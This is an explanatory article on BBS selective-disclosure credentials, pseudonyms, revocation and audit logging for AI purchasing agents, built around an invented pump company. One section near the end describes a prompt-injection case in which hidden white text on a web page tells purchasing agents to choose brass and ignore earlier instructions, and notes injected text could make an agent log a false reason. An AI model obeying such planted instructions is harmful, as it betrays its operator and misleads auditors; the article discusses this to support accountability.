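The number e prevents anyone from combining signatures to forge a new one. If every signature had the same denominator, anyone could add two of them and halve the result to get a valid signature on the average of the two sets of numbers. Because e depends on the claims, different credentials almost never share a denominator. Academic versions of BBS choose e at random. Looker and colleagues compute it from a hash instead, which protects issuers whose source of randomness is poor and also blocks some of the best known attacks.

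When the credential arrives, the wallet knows A, e and all ten claims, so it can compute B. It wants to confirm that (x + e)A = B without knowing x, and the pairing test does this:

h(A, W + eP₂) = h(B, P₂).

The left side equals h(A, P₂)ˣ⁺ᵉ, which matches the right side only if the issuer really divided B by x + e.

### Proving possession without showing the signature

The wallet cannot send (A, e) to the suppliers. The same 80 bytes would turn up at each of them, and checking the signature would require B, which depends on all ten claims. Instead, the wallet disguises the signature. For each supplier it picks two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and computes three points:

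D = r₂B

A′ = r₁r₂A

B′ = r₁D − eA′.

These points preserve the relation to the issuer's key. The signature equation rearranges to xA = B − eA. Multiplying both sides by r₁r₂ gives xA′ = r₁D − eA′, and the right side is B′. The supplier can therefore run the pairing test, h(A′, W) = h(B′, P₂), without seeing A, e or B.

This test isn't enough by itself. A dishonest supplier could take A′ and B′ from a presentation it had received, multiply both by the same number and pass the test elsewhere. The wallet also has to show that the three points come from a signature on the four claims it is showing. It does so by proving that it knows numbers that satisfy two equations. One is the definition of B′ above. The other is

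P₁ + dQ₁ + (the four shown terms mᵢHᵢ) = r₃D − (the six hidden terms mⱼHⱼ),

where r₃ = 1/r₂. This is the formula for B with the hidden terms moved to the other side, since r₃D = B. The supplier can compute the whole left side, which I will call V for short, and it knows every point on the right. It doesn't know r₁, e, r₃ or the six hidden numbers.

An Ed25519 signature, with s = r + cx, already demonstrates knowledge of a secret number x by masking it with a random number r. The BBS proof does the same for nine secrets at once:

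1. The wallet picks a random mask for each secret: kₑ for e, k₁ for r₁, k₃ for r₃, and a kⱼ for each hidden claim.
2. It computes two points from the masks: T₁ = kₑA′ + k₁D, and T₂ = k₃D + (the sum of the six kⱼHⱼ).
3. It hashes A′, B′, D, T₁, T₂, d, the shown claims, their positions and a presentation header to get a number c. The presentation header is text that belongs to this one proof, such as the supplier's challenge and name.
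4. It computes the responses sₑ = kₑ + ce, s₁ = k₁ − cr₁, s₃ = k₃ − cr₃, and sⱼ = kⱼ + cmⱼ for each hidden claim.

The wallet sends the four claims, the three points, the nine responses and c. The supplier computes

T₁ = cB′ + sₑA′ + s₁D

T₂ = cV + s₃D + (the sum of the six sⱼHⱼ).

For an honest proof, all the terms that contain c cancel, leaving the same T₁ and T₂ that the wallet started from. The supplier hashes them with the other inputs and checks that it gets the same c. If the agent had changed "Netherlands" to "Norway", V would be different, so T₂ would be too, and the hash wouldn't match. The supplier then runs the pairing test, and if that also succeeds, it accepts the four claims.

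An example with small numbers shows why the responses reveal nothing. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 101, the hidden number is 20, c is 7 and the mask is 55. The response is 55 + 7 × 20 = 195, which wraps around to 94. If the hidden number had been 30 and the mask 86, the response would also have been 94. Every possible hidden number has exactly one mask that leads to 94, and all masks are equally likely, so the supplier learns nothing about the hidden number from the response. The three points hide the signature in the same way. For any signature this issuer has made, exactly one choice of r₁ and r₂ would produce the A′ and D that the supplier received. Even the issuer cannot tell which credential a proof came from, although it knows x and may have kept a copy of every signature.

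As with Ed25519, keeping these values hidden depends on using new random numbers every time. If a wallet used the same ones for two suppliers, anyone with both proofs could work out the hidden numbers mⱼ, along with e, r₁ and r₃, and from these the signature itself. Looker and colleagues warn about reused randomness in general terms. With AI agents, it could happen if an operator started two copies of an agent from one saved state and also copied the state of the random-number generator. The copies would then produce proofs with identical masks.

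### Size and speed

The three points take up 3 × 48 = 144 bytes, and sₑ, s₁, s₃ and c take up 4 × 32 = 128, for a total of 272 bytes. Each hidden claim adds 32 bytes, so a proof with six hidden claims is 272 + 32 × 6 = 464 bytes long. This matches the proof length in the draft's test case with ten messages, four of them shown. A shown claim adds nothing to the proof, but the wallet has to send the claim as well.

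According to the formulas, the wallet in this example performs 24 multiplications of a point by a number and no pairings, while the supplier performs 16 multiplications and two pairings. With a well-optimized library on a modern processor, a pairing on this curve takes roughly a millisecond or less and a multiplication takes a fraction of that, so each side should need a few milliseconds. This is an estimate from the operation counts, not a benchmark, but it would have to be hundreds of times too low for the computation to matter next to the time a language model takes to write its message.

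### What can still link two presentations

Looker and colleagues promise unlinkability only for the proof itself. A supplier also sees the revealed claims, and some claims can identify a company almost as well as its name. Lindemeer's agent hides its audit date because Norrvik probably audited only one Dutch purchasing agent on 12 March 2026. The four claims it does show could still identify Lindemeer if Norrvik has only two or three clients in the Netherlands.

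The header is riskier because the wallet has to reveal it every time. Looker and colleagues require issuers to use the same header for many holders, so a country or a version number is acceptable, but an email address or a very precise expiry date isn't. The proof also reveals how many claims the issuer signed and the positions of the disclosed ones, so issuers should pad their lists to a common length and keep a fixed order. An issuer could still track Lindemeer by signing its credential with a key that it uses for nobody else. And if the agent contacts all ten suppliers from the same network address, they could use that address to link its visits, which the cryptography can't prevent.

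The wallet also has to leave out the agent's DID and the signature from the matching key, both of which the earlier presentation included, because either would identify the agent to every supplier. Without them, the wallet proves only that it has the issuer's signature. A supplier can't reuse the proof elsewhere, because the proof covers that supplier's challenge. But a thief who copies the stored signature and the ten claims can compute new proofs, and so can the credential service, which knows both. If the agent later places an order this way, Lindemeer could argue that the service forged it. An extension called blind BBS addresses both problems by having the issuer also sign a secret of the holder's without seeing it.

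When Lindemeer places an order, it has to show its name, so suppliers can recognise it. BBS still hides Anna de Wit and anything else the supplier doesn't need, but unlinkability no longer achieves much. Unlinkability is most useful for what an agent does before it commits to anything, such as asking for prices.

The spending limit is harder to handle. To show that the limit is high enough for the order without revealing it, the wallet needs a range proof, an additional proof that a hidden number lies within certain bounds. For this to work, the issuer must sign the limit as a number rather than as a hash, because hashes don't preserve numerical order. Looker and colleagues allow for this but leave the range proof to other specifications.

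The presentation header can contain the text of the order, in which case a valid proof is also a signature on the order. Looker and colleagues compare this to a group signature, where the group is everyone who has a credential from the same issuer. If the wallet reveals Lindemeer's name, the supplier can connect the order to a company. Otherwise, the supplier knows only that some member of the group signed.

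### BBS, BBS+ and other names

BBS is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who described the scheme in 2004 as part of a group signature protocol. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya turned it into a stand-alone signature the same year. In 2006, Au, Susilo and Mu published the first version with a security proof. That version, later called BBS+, contains an extra random number, which makes the signature 112 bytes long on BLS12-381.

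In 2023, Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu proved that the extra number is unnecessary. The draft by Looker and colleagues builds mainly on that work, so its signature (A, e) is 80 bytes long. The current scheme is therefore closer to the BBS of 2004 than to BBS+.

*BBS Cryptosuite v2023* (Looker and Steele, 2023) calls the signatures BBS+, an older name that is still on the cover page of W3C's *Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0*. In W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025), Greg Bernstein, who works on both the CFRG and the W3C specifications, describes relatives such as BBS# ("BBS sharp") as designs in which the issuer and the verifier are the same party. They wouldn't suit a supplier that has never dealt with the credential service.

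### From a W3C credential to BBS messages

BBS signs a list of messages, but a W3C credential is a structured document. It is written in JSON-LD, a form of the data format JSON in which every term has a web address that fixes its meaning. A set of rules called a cryptosuite turns this document into something a signature algorithm can sign. In W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), Dave Longley explains that the BBS cryptosuite breaks the entire credential into individual statements, each of which becomes one message. A statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "this agent – country – Netherlands".

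A credential with ten claims contains more than ten statements. Suppose Lindemeer's spending limit has an amount and a currency, and the entry for Anna de Wit has a name and a role. Each takes three statements, one to link it to the agent and two for its contents. The other eight claims, including the expiry date, take one statement each. The credential also needs statements for its issuer (one), its type (two), its link to the agent (one) and where to check for revocation (five). That makes 23 statements, or 24 counting the entry for the agent's own type.

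The issuer doesn't let the holder hide all of them. If the expiry date were optional, the holder of an expired credential could simply leave it out. The suite therefore allows the issuer to make some statements mandatory, so that they appear in every presentation. The process has two stages. At the first, the credential service creates a base proof:

1. Its software converts the credential into statements in a standard order. Sporny says W3C needed six years to standardize this step.
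2. The issuer supplies a list of JSON pointers, which are paths such as "/validUntil", to mark the mandatory parts.
3. The software hashes the mandatory statements and puts the hash in the BBS header.
4. It signs the remaining statements as BBS messages and sends the signature to the wallet, along with the pointers and a secret key for scrambling labels.

Some parts of a credential have no identifier, so the software labels them with numbers, in an order that can depend on the hidden claims. Unless the labels are scrambled with the secret key, they could reveal something about a claim that the holder withheld.

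In the second stage, the wallet creates a derived proof for each supplier. It picks the optional statements to show, computes a BBS proof and sends a shortened credential. The base proof stays in the wallet because it contains the signature. According to W3C's test suite, a derived proof is a list of five or six parts, including the BBS proof, a table of labels and two lists of positions.

If the service makes the issuer, the two types and the expiry date mandatory in the 23-statement version, 19 messages remain. To show the country, the permitted action and the auditor, the wallet must also show the statement that links the credential to the agent. It hides the other 15 messages, and the BBS proof grows from 464 to 272 + 32 × 15 = 752 bytes.

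Mandatory statements need as much care as the header, because the header contains their hash. If the service made Lindemeer's name mandatory, the agent would have to name its operator in every request for a quote. If it made too few statements mandatory, a supplier might see permission to order parts but not a restriction the issuer had attached. The supplier should therefore infer nothing from a missing claim, and should ask for the limit before it accepts an order.

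The suite turns each whole statement into one message, so it can't easily support a range proof on an amount inside the statement. The researcher Dan Yamamoto has worked on splitting each statement into its subject, predicate and object, so that software can prove things about a single value. Longley points out that the wallet then has the extra work of proving that the pieces belong together. Stephen Curran argued at the January meeting that W3C should add this capability now, because nobody would return to it in five years. Manu Sporny preferred to publish something imperfect soon, because people would adopt systems with worse privacy if W3C delayed another few years.

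### Other ways to hide claims

SD-JWT, a format from the IETF, hides claims using only hashes and an ordinary signature. For each claim, the issuer picks a random string, called a salt, and hashes it with the claim. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To show the country, the wallet sends the signed list, the country and its salt, and the supplier checks that the country and salt hash to an entry in the list. Without the salts, a supplier could find Lindemeer's spending limit by hashing every round number up to a million and comparing the results with the list.

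SD-JWT works with existing keys and is far simpler to program than BBS. But the wallet sends the same hashes and signature every time, so two suppliers can see that they received the same credential. To avoid this, the issuer can produce a batch of copies with different salts. The wallet uses each copy once, so it needs ten copies for ten suppliers. Suppliers can't link the copies to each other, but the issuer can recognise any copy that a supplier shows it.

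W3C's *Data Integrity ECDSA Cryptosuites v1.0* (2024) describes a related method for JSON-LD credentials. ECDSA is a widely used signature algorithm that many phones and security chips support. In the suite's selective mode, the issuer signs each optional statement separately with a one-time key, and the wallet forwards only the signatures it needs. The one-time public key is the same every time the credential is presented, so these presentations can be linked too.

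A more ambitious approach keeps the ordinary ECDSA credential and hides it behind a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The wallet proves that it has a credential with a valid ECDSA signature that contains the four shown claims. BBS proofs are also zero-knowledge proofs, but BBS was designed to make them short. A proof over ECDSA has to cover each step of a hash function and a signature check that weren't designed for this purpose, so it is much larger and slower to compute. However, issuers can keep their existing keys and hardware. Google's Longfellow ZK is the best-known design, and members debated whether to adopt it on the IETF mailing list for CFRG in October 2026.

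| Method | Hides withheld claims | Suppliers can link presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 on the full text | No | Yes |
| SD-JWT | Yes | Yes, unless the wallet uses each copy only once |
| W3C's selective mode for ECDSA | Yes | Yes |
| BBS | Yes | Only through shown claims, headers and similar details |
| Zero-knowledge proof over ECDSA | Yes | Only through shown claims and similar details |

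If an agent always names its operator, SD-JWT does most of what BBS does with less effort. The added complexity of BBS and proofs over ECDSA is justified when the agent has a reason to stay unrecognised.

### Why the standard is unfinished

W3C (2026) published the latest Candidate Recommendation Draft of the BBS suite on 7 April. The suite can't move beyond this stage until every feature, including the optional ones, has at least two independent implementations. The W3C test suite lists five implementers on the issuing side: Digital Bazaar, Grotto Networking, Procivis, SpruceID and Trential. But Sporny said in January that the group was struggling to get people to write implementations.

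The larger obstacle is the CFRG draft on which the suite depends. The group's panel of cryptographers had already reviewed it by March 2025, when Bernstein hoped for a last call, the final round of comments. In January 2026 he told the W3C group that the core looked stable and should have been finished a year or two earlier. He added that the research group tends to slow down when asked to hurry. Six months later, *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS* (Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) reported only two small changes to the core: a reorganisation that removes redundant checks and a new notation for intermediate values. Its next steps included deciding whether to request another panel review. Revision 13 appeared on 13 October. Even the finished version will have "informational" status, which is not a standard in the IETF's system.

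The extensions are less settled than the core. Blind BBS and pseudonyms (which let one verifier recognise a returning holder) both affect the test vectors, the examples programmers use to check their code. If CFRG changes the underlying calculation, W3C has to regenerate its own test vectors. Bernstein called this his biggest problem in finishing version 1.0 of the suite.

European requirements also create pressure for more features. The EU is considering BBS credentials for its digital identity wallet, but according to Curran, BBS has no chance there unless it can work with ECDSA keys in hardware. Bernstein and colleagues propose a more modular design in which a wallet can show a claim, hide it, or send a commitment, a value that fixes the claim without revealing it. The wallet proves that the commitment matches the signed claim, and a separate module can then prove something about the committed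 value, for example that a spending limit is at least €18,000. They report that an EU technical specification already uses this idea. It would solve Lindemeer's problem with the limit, but it would also be another feature to specify.

### What a quantum computer would break

BBS relies on the difficulty of recovering the issuer's secret key x from its public key W = xP₂. Looker and colleagues give two figures for the best known attacks on BLS12-381 with ordinary computers, about 2¹¹⁷ steps and about 2¹²⁶. Both are below the target of 2¹²⁸ but still far too many to carry out. Someone with a large quantum computer could recover x and sign any claims in the issuer's name, which would make every credential from that issuer worthless as evidence.

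Old proofs would also become less reliable as evidence, because a forger could backdate a new one, as with a revoked key. A supplier with a stored proof from 2026 would need a reliable record of when the proof arrived, protected by something a quantum computer can't break.

The withheld claims would remain secret, however. Every possible value of a hidden claim fits the proof equally well, so a supplier that archived Lindemeer's requests could not work out the right one later, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of x. Looker and colleagues call this everlasting privacy. It covers the proofs that suppliers receive but not the signature in the wallet, and it assumes that the wallet's random numbers were unpredictable.

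Quantum-resistant replacements for BBS don't yet offer both selective disclosure and unlinkable presentations. The W3C group's January plans covered four ordinary signature algorithms, including Dilithium and Falcon, but progress was slow because nobody had volunteered to edit the text. The group wanted to add selective disclosure by reusing the functions it had written for ECDSA, which would hide claims but leave presentations linkable. Quantum-resistant anonymous credentials are still a research topic, and one proposal reached the CFRG mailing list in October 2026.

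On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, said there was no immediate threat to the public and excluded the newer US post-quantum standards. BBS, Ed25519 and ECDSA are not among those standards, so the statement leaves open whether they are affected. An issuer that adopts BBS now should plan to replace its keys and algorithm at short notice. If a weakness affected BLS12-381, the danger would be forged credentials, and the six claims that Lindemeer withheld would still be safe.

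## Linking, tracing and revoking: how a private credential stays accountable

When Lindemeer's agent sends a BBS proof to a supplier, the supplier can't tell whether the same agent has asked before. Lindemeer wants this privacy while it collects prices. But suppose an anonymous agent reserves 400 valves, lets the reservation lapse, and does the same on the next two mornings. The supplier can't turn the agent away, because each proof appears to come from a new agent. It also can't bill anyone or have the credential revoked, because even the credential service can't tell which credential produced the proofs.

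BBS prevents the agent from being recognised, but accountability requires that somebody can recognise it at some point. Several techniques make recognition possible, and each gives up some privacy to a different party.

### What still gives an agent away

An agent's requests can be linked by their content, as well as by a DID or a fixed network address. If, on Tuesday morning, ten suppliers each receive a request for 400 valves of an unusual size from an anonymous Dutch agent, they can guess that the requests come from one buyer.

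The risk from the disclosed claims is harder to judge, because each claim looks harmless by itself. Suppose the credential service has signed 20,000 agent credentials with one key. A proof that shows no claims could come from any of them. Each claim the agent shows then rules out the agents with a different value. The shares in this table are invented, but not extreme:

| What the supplier sees | Share of the remaining agents that match | Agents left |
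|---|---|---|
| The issuer's key | All | 20,000 |
| Country: Netherlands | 1 in 20 | 1,000 |
| Permitted action: order parts and freight | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Auditor: Norrvik Assurance | 2 in 25 | 8 |
| Expiry: 31 December 2026 | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| Audit date: 12 March 2026 | 1 in 250 | Almost certainly 1 |

Lindemeer shows the first four claims when it asks for a price, and only four of the 20,000 agents match them. A supplier that knows the Dutch pump industry might guess which of the four is Lindemeer's. If audits are spread evenly over 250 working days, the chance that none of the other three agents shares Lindemeer's audit date is (249/250)³, or about 98.8%.

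Revealing only the quarter in which the audit took place would still leave Lindemeer alone in its group 42% of the time. The statement "audited within the last twelve months" is much safer, and it doesn't shrink the group at all if the service already requires a yearly audit. The wallet could prove it with a range proof, which *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) includes among the extra proofs that can accompany a BBS proof.

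An issuer that used a different key for every 200 customers would shrink the starting group from 20,000 to 200. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* describes how a dishonest issuer could also single out one holder by giving them a separate revocation list, and it describes a partial defence. Wallet software that serves many customers can compare their credentials and warn a customer whose credential uses a key or list that no other customer's does.

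### A different name for every supplier

A pseudonym lets a supplier recognise a returning agent without letting two suppliers link their records of it. In a talk recorded in the minutes of W3C CCG (2024), W3C's community group for credentials, Greg Bernstein proposed that the wallet compute the pseudonyms from a secret number. If the issuer instead signed a separate credential for each verifier (here, each supplier), he said, it would have to produce many near-duplicate credentials. It would also know every pseudonym, so it could follow the holder from one verifier to the next.

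The simplest formula appears in the January 2025 version of a companion draft to the BBS scheme, *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025). Each supplier has a context, which is a public text such as its web address. The wallet hashes the context to a point U on the curve and multiplies it by its secret number n. The pseudonym is

N = nU.

The same supplier always gets the same N. Another supplier has a different U and gets a different N, and there is no known practical way to tell whether the two N values come from the same n.

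An agent could cheat by sending a random point, so the issuer has to sign n and the wallet has to prove that it used the signed value. But the issuer mustn't learn n, or it could compute Lindemeer's pseudonym for every supplier. They manage this with a blind signature:

1. The wallet picks a random number a and sends the credential service the point aJ + bJ₀. J and J₀ are two more generators, and b is a random number that hides a. The wallet also proves that it knows a and b.
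2. The service picks its own random number t. It adds the wallet's point and tJ to the sum B that it is about to sign, and returns t with the signature.
3. The wallet computes n = a + t.

If a thief copies *a* and applies for a credential with it, the service adds a different number *t*, so the thief can't take over Lindemeer's pseudonyms.

When the agent contacts a supplier, the BBS proof treats n as one more hidden claim, with a mask kₙ and a response sₙ = kₙ + cn. The wallet also computes T₃ = kₙU and includes N and T₃ in the hash that produces c. The supplier computes

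T₃ = sₙU − cN

and checks that the hash comes out the same. For an honest proof, this works because (kₙ + cn)U − cnU = kₙU. The same sₙ also has to satisfy the equation for the signed claims, so an agent can't use one secret for its signature and another for its pseudonym. The responses for n and b add 64 bytes and the pseudonym adds 48, so the 464-byte proof from the price request becomes 576 bytes in total.

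The hidden n also stops the credential service from forging orders in Lindemeer's name, because only someone who knows n can now produce a valid proof.

In return, the supplier can keep a file on how often this agent asks for prices and which quotes it turns down. If the agent later shows Lindemeer's name together with the same pseudonym, the supplier can link the entire file to Lindemeer. The wallet can prevent this by leaving the pseudonym out of the order or using a separate context for orders. A supplier that wants to keep less data can put the date in its context, so that every agent gets a new pseudonym each day. The wallet also has to check whose context it is using, because if all ten suppliers asked for the context "valves", they would all receive the same pseudonym.

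Blocking a pseudonym works only if the agent can't get another one. The current version of the draft, *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), lets the issuer reuse t when it renews a credential, so that holders can keep their pseudonyms if they want to. But an operator that suppliers have blocked can apply for a new credential with a new value of a and get a pseudonym they don't recognize, unless the issuer limits how many credentials it gets.

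A large quantum computer could recover n from N and U, and then link all of Lindemeer's pseudonyms. The BBS proof itself doesn't have this weakness. Kalos and Bernstein reduce the problem by replacing n with several secrets. With three secrets, the pseudonym becomes

N = (n₀ + n₁z + n₂z²)U,

where z is a hash of the context. The bracket is a polynomial in z, and each pseudonym would give the attacker its value at one point. Any three values fit some polynomial with three coefficients, so three pseudonyms from one wallet look no different from three unrelated ones. A fourth value gives the connection away. Lindemeer would therefore need ten secrets for its ten suppliers, which makes the proof 288 bytes longer. Kalos and Bernstein have yet to publish their proof of this property.

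### Who can put a name to a proof

A pseudonym lets the supplier refuse the agent that keeps reserving valves, but the supplier can't bill anyone unless somebody can connect the proof to a company.

The 2004 group signature scheme from which BBS comes had a manager who could identify which member made a signature. Every signature contained an encrypted copy of the value A from the member's credential. The manager decrypted A and looked it up in a list of members. The current BBS draft leaves out this tracing mechanism.

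Verifiable encryption can put it back. Suppose an arbitration office, the opener, has a private key y and publishes Y = yP₁. When Lindemeer's agent asks for a price, its wallet picks a random number q and encrypts the hidden registration number m₂ as two points:

E₁ = qP₁

E₂ = m₂P₁ + qY.

The supplier can't read these. The opener can compute E₂ − yE₁, which equals m₂P₁. It then computes the corresponding point for each company in the trade register until one matches, which takes minutes even for a few million companies. To stop Lindemeer from encrypting a competitor's number, the wallet proves that the m₂ in E₂ is the one the issuer signed. This proof works the same way as the one for the pseudonym, with one response used in two equations. The two points and one extra response add 128 bytes.

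The supplier stores the two points and normally never uses them. If the agent causes damage, the supplier sends them to the opener with its evidence. The opener should have to prove that it decrypted correctly, because otherwise it could blame any company.

Kalos and Bernstein offer a simpler arrangement. In their invented example, a company buys hazardous chemicals under a different pseudonym from each vendor, so that the vendors can't collude on prices or work out its formulas. The company gives its secret n to a public monitor, and the vendors report every sale with the pseudonym and context. The monitor can then compute all of the company's pseudonyms and add up its purchases. Bernstein's 2024 talk used a more everyday example, in which shops can't track a customer's toilet paper purchases but an authority can check for hoarding.

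The monitor needs this overview to notice hoarding, but it also sees every purchase by every honest company. An opener sees only the cases that suppliers send it, but it could open any proof it obtained, as could a thief who copied y. Splitting y into two numbers that add up to it, and giving one to each of two organisations, means that neither can open a proof alone. Under either arrangement, a quantum computer could calculate y from Y and decrypt the registration number in every stored proof.

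An opener isn't worth the trouble for an order on thirty days' credit, because the supplier can insist on seeing Lindemeer's name before shipping. An opener is useful where an agent can do harm before it has any reason to give a name, as with the reservations.

### Taking a credential back

Suppose Norrvik finds a serious fault in June and withdraws its audit. The credential doesn't expire until December, so suppliers need another way to find out.

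The W3C method records revocations in a list of bits. The credential contains the address of a list and a position in it, say 94,567. The issuer signs and publishes the list, and a 1 at that position means the credential is revoked. The supplier downloads the entire list to check that one bit, so the issuer can't tell from the download which position the supplier wanted. A list has at least 131,072 positions, or 16 kilobytes before compression. The privacy is weaker if the issuer has assigned only 200 of them.

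The position is unique to the credential, so showing it to ten suppliers identifies the agent as surely as a serial number would. W3C therefore urges issuers to let holders hide it, but a supplier that can't see the position can't check for revocation. A supplier that has seen it can also keep checking after the sale. It would learn within hours that Lindemeer's credential was no longer valid, even if the two companies no longer did business. W3C suggests reissuing credentials regularly, for example every three months, with a new position each time.

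An accumulator lets the agent prove that its credential is still valid without showing which one it is. The issuer gives every credential a hidden number y and combines all the valid ones into a single public point K. With a secret number v, it gives each holder a second point, called a witness:

F = K/(y + v).

This has the same form as a BBS signature, A = B/(x + e), so the wallet can prove in much the same way that it has a valid F for the hidden y in its credential. To revoke a credential with the number y*, the issuer replaces K with K* = K/(y* + v) and publishes y*. All other holders can then update their own witnesses:

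F* = (F − K*)/(y* − y).

For the revoked holder, y* − y is zero, so it can't compute a new witness.

The drawback is that each wallet must update after every revocation. If the service revokes 50 of its 20,000 credentials a day, the wallets together perform about a million updates a day, and an agent offline for a month has 1,500 to catch up on. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) acknowledges that accumulators close the privacy gap but chooses a list of bits because accumulators scale badly. The supplier also loses the ability to find out later whether the issuer has revoked the credential behind an unpaid order.

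The third method is to let credentials expire quickly. The service issues a new one every night until Norrvik withdraws the audit. Suppliers don't have to look anything up. All credentials issued on the same night should expire at the same moment, or the expiry time would become an identifier. A revoked agent can carry on until midnight, and if the service is down for a day, every honest agent stops working.

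For anonymous price requests, daily expiry seems the best of the three because a few hours' delay does little harm. Lindemeer shows its name when it places an order anyway, so the position in the list reveals nothing more about who is buying, and the supplier gets an up-to-date answer.

None of these methods identifies the credential that the issuer should revoke. If the agent that reserved the valves used only a pseudonym, someone has to open one of its proofs first.

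### Tracing one bad order

Suppose the supplier delivers 400 brass valves to Lindemeer. Anna de Wit wanted stainless steel, and brass corrodes in her pumps. Lindemeer refuses to pay the €18,000 and denies that it ordered anything. To trace the order to Lindemeer, three parties must have kept records:

- **The supplier** has the order and the BBS proof that covers it, which discloses Lindemeer's name and the agent's permission. It also needs the challenge it sent, the issuer's public key, the signed revocation list from that day and reliable evidence of the date. With these, an arbitrator can repeat every check.
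- **The credential service** has the file from the application, with the register entry, de Wit's signed mandate, Norrvik's certificate and the wallet's answer to the challenge. Without this file, only the service's word connects the credential to Lindemeer.
- **Lindemeer** has de Wit's instruction to the agent, the agent's record of what it did, and a record of who had access to the key.

If the purchasing agent had passed the job to a sub-agent, the supplier would also need the credential that connects the two.

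The first two sets of records show that Lindemeer is answerable for the order, but not how stainless steel became brass. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe the same problem with a plane ticket. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or who owes a refund.

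They propose that each party record its own part. The user's software records instructions and approvals, the agents record their actions and what they delegate, and the service records the request as it arrived. Another type of record tracks changes in the agent's permissions. All the records share a trace identifier, so an auditor can put them in order. In the valve case, the auditor would compare de Wit's instruction with the order the supplier received. If the instruction reads "stainless steel" and the order reads "brass", the mistake happened at Lindemeer. If both read "stainless steel", the supplier shipped the wrong valves.

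### Logs, and who writes them

Lindemeer's records are the weakest of the three sets, because Lindemeer could rewrite them after the dispute starts. A hash chain makes this harder. The agent's software signs each log entry, and each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry from May changes every hash after it.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) points out two gaps. Lindemeer can cut off the end of the log, because the first 900 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are still a valid chain. It can also keep two chains and show one to the supplier and the other to its insurer.

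A transparency service closes both gaps, as long as the software registers each entry promptly. The service is an outside party that keeps a log it can only add to. Lindemeer's software sends it the hash of each new entry, and the service logs the hash and returns a signed receipt. The service typically arranges its entries in a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top, so a receipt needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that an entry is among a million others. If Lindemeer later drops the entry or produces a different one, the receipt reveals the discrepancy. The service could be dishonest, so Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering important records with several services and comparing them.

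A receipt proves that an entry existed at a certain time, but not that the entry was true. The agent's own software writes the log, and if that software is faulty or malicious, it can sign and register a false entry as easily as a true one. Sokolov makes this point about signed records in general. He suggests tying each record to a hardware-signed statement about the machine, but concedes that the record would still be the agent's own report, not an independent observation.

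In his payment example, a person allows an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The agent's record contains hashes of this permission, the payment instruction and the result. The recipient can still compare these hashes with the documents it has seen and reject an action number that has come up before. This exposes a swapped permission or a repeated payment, but not a false entry about something the recipient never saw.

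Records kept by parties with opposite interests are therefore better evidence than a more detailed log kept by one of them. If the supplier signs an acknowledgement of the order and sends it back, each side has the other's signature on the same text, and neither can change it alone. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same principle by having the service record what it received rather than what the agent reported. They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

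### When nobody wanted the order

Suppose all the records are accurate and complete, and they show that the agent switched to brass after reading a web page about valves. The page contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for purchasing agents to choose brass and ignore earlier instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the pages it reads as the same kind of text, and can mistake one for the other. Developers train models to resist such attacks, but no known method stops all of them.

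The supplier's checks all succeed because the credential is genuine and the order is within its limits. But nobody at Lindemeer wanted brass valves, and the model had no plan of its own to buy them. The person who wrote the page wanted the order, and no credential identifies that person.

The credential therefore establishes who has to answer for the order, but not who intended it. This may be enough for the supplier. Lindemeer chose to let an agent spend its money, much as it might employ a human buyer who could be deceived, and it can prevent the mistake more easily than the supplier can. But if the supplier wrote the hidden line itself, it would have complete evidence for an order it had obtained by fraud, and a court that looked only at the signatures would wrongly rule in its favor.

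To find the author, Lindemeer needs a copy of the page as the agent read it, since the author can remove the line later. Separate software should save the copy, because an injected instruction could also tell the agent to give a false reason in its log. A receipt from a transparency service protects the supplier too, because without one, any operator that regretted a purchase could write a malicious page afterwards and blame it for the purchase.

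To reduce the damage, de Wit could lower the €20,000 limit or require her approval for new suppliers. But Kühlewind and Birkholz list the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its user wants, among the problems their records don't solve.

### The people behind the agents

Lindemeer is a company and mostly wants to hide commercial information. Flanagan is more concerned about people. Her examples include people who need an agent to use websites because of a disability, are looking for affordable housing or are managing an illness. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flying, while an instruction to an agent might also show that the traveller has a certain medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview they need to keep from their current employer.

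Nobody in such a transaction needs all of this, but a stable identifier would let someone assemble it from several services. Flanagan notes that a service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user, and can check the agent's authority without knowing who granted it. She worries that the information agents exchange to gain trust will make people traceable anyway, and compares this to the tracking of people across websites, which the industry has spent years trying to limit.

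She also thinks liability may be the best reason to identify agents, and supporters of traceability begin their argument with it. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on the subject, arguing that it is hard to audit anything or hold anyone to account when agents work across many services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that a session with the same name took place at the later meeting in San Francisco. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that financial rules, such as the EU's payment services directive, require companies to be able to attribute and audit transactions. Their plane ticket example also shows that the user whose privacy is at stake may need the trace to get a refund.

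Both sides have a point, and they disagree less about orders than about the interactions that precede them. A supplier that ships goods on credit needs the buyer's name, but a shop answering a question about prices needs at most a pseudonym, which is enough for it to turn away a nuisance. For agents that act for private individuals, anonymity or a pseudonym seems the right default, with a name requested only when money or safety is involved.

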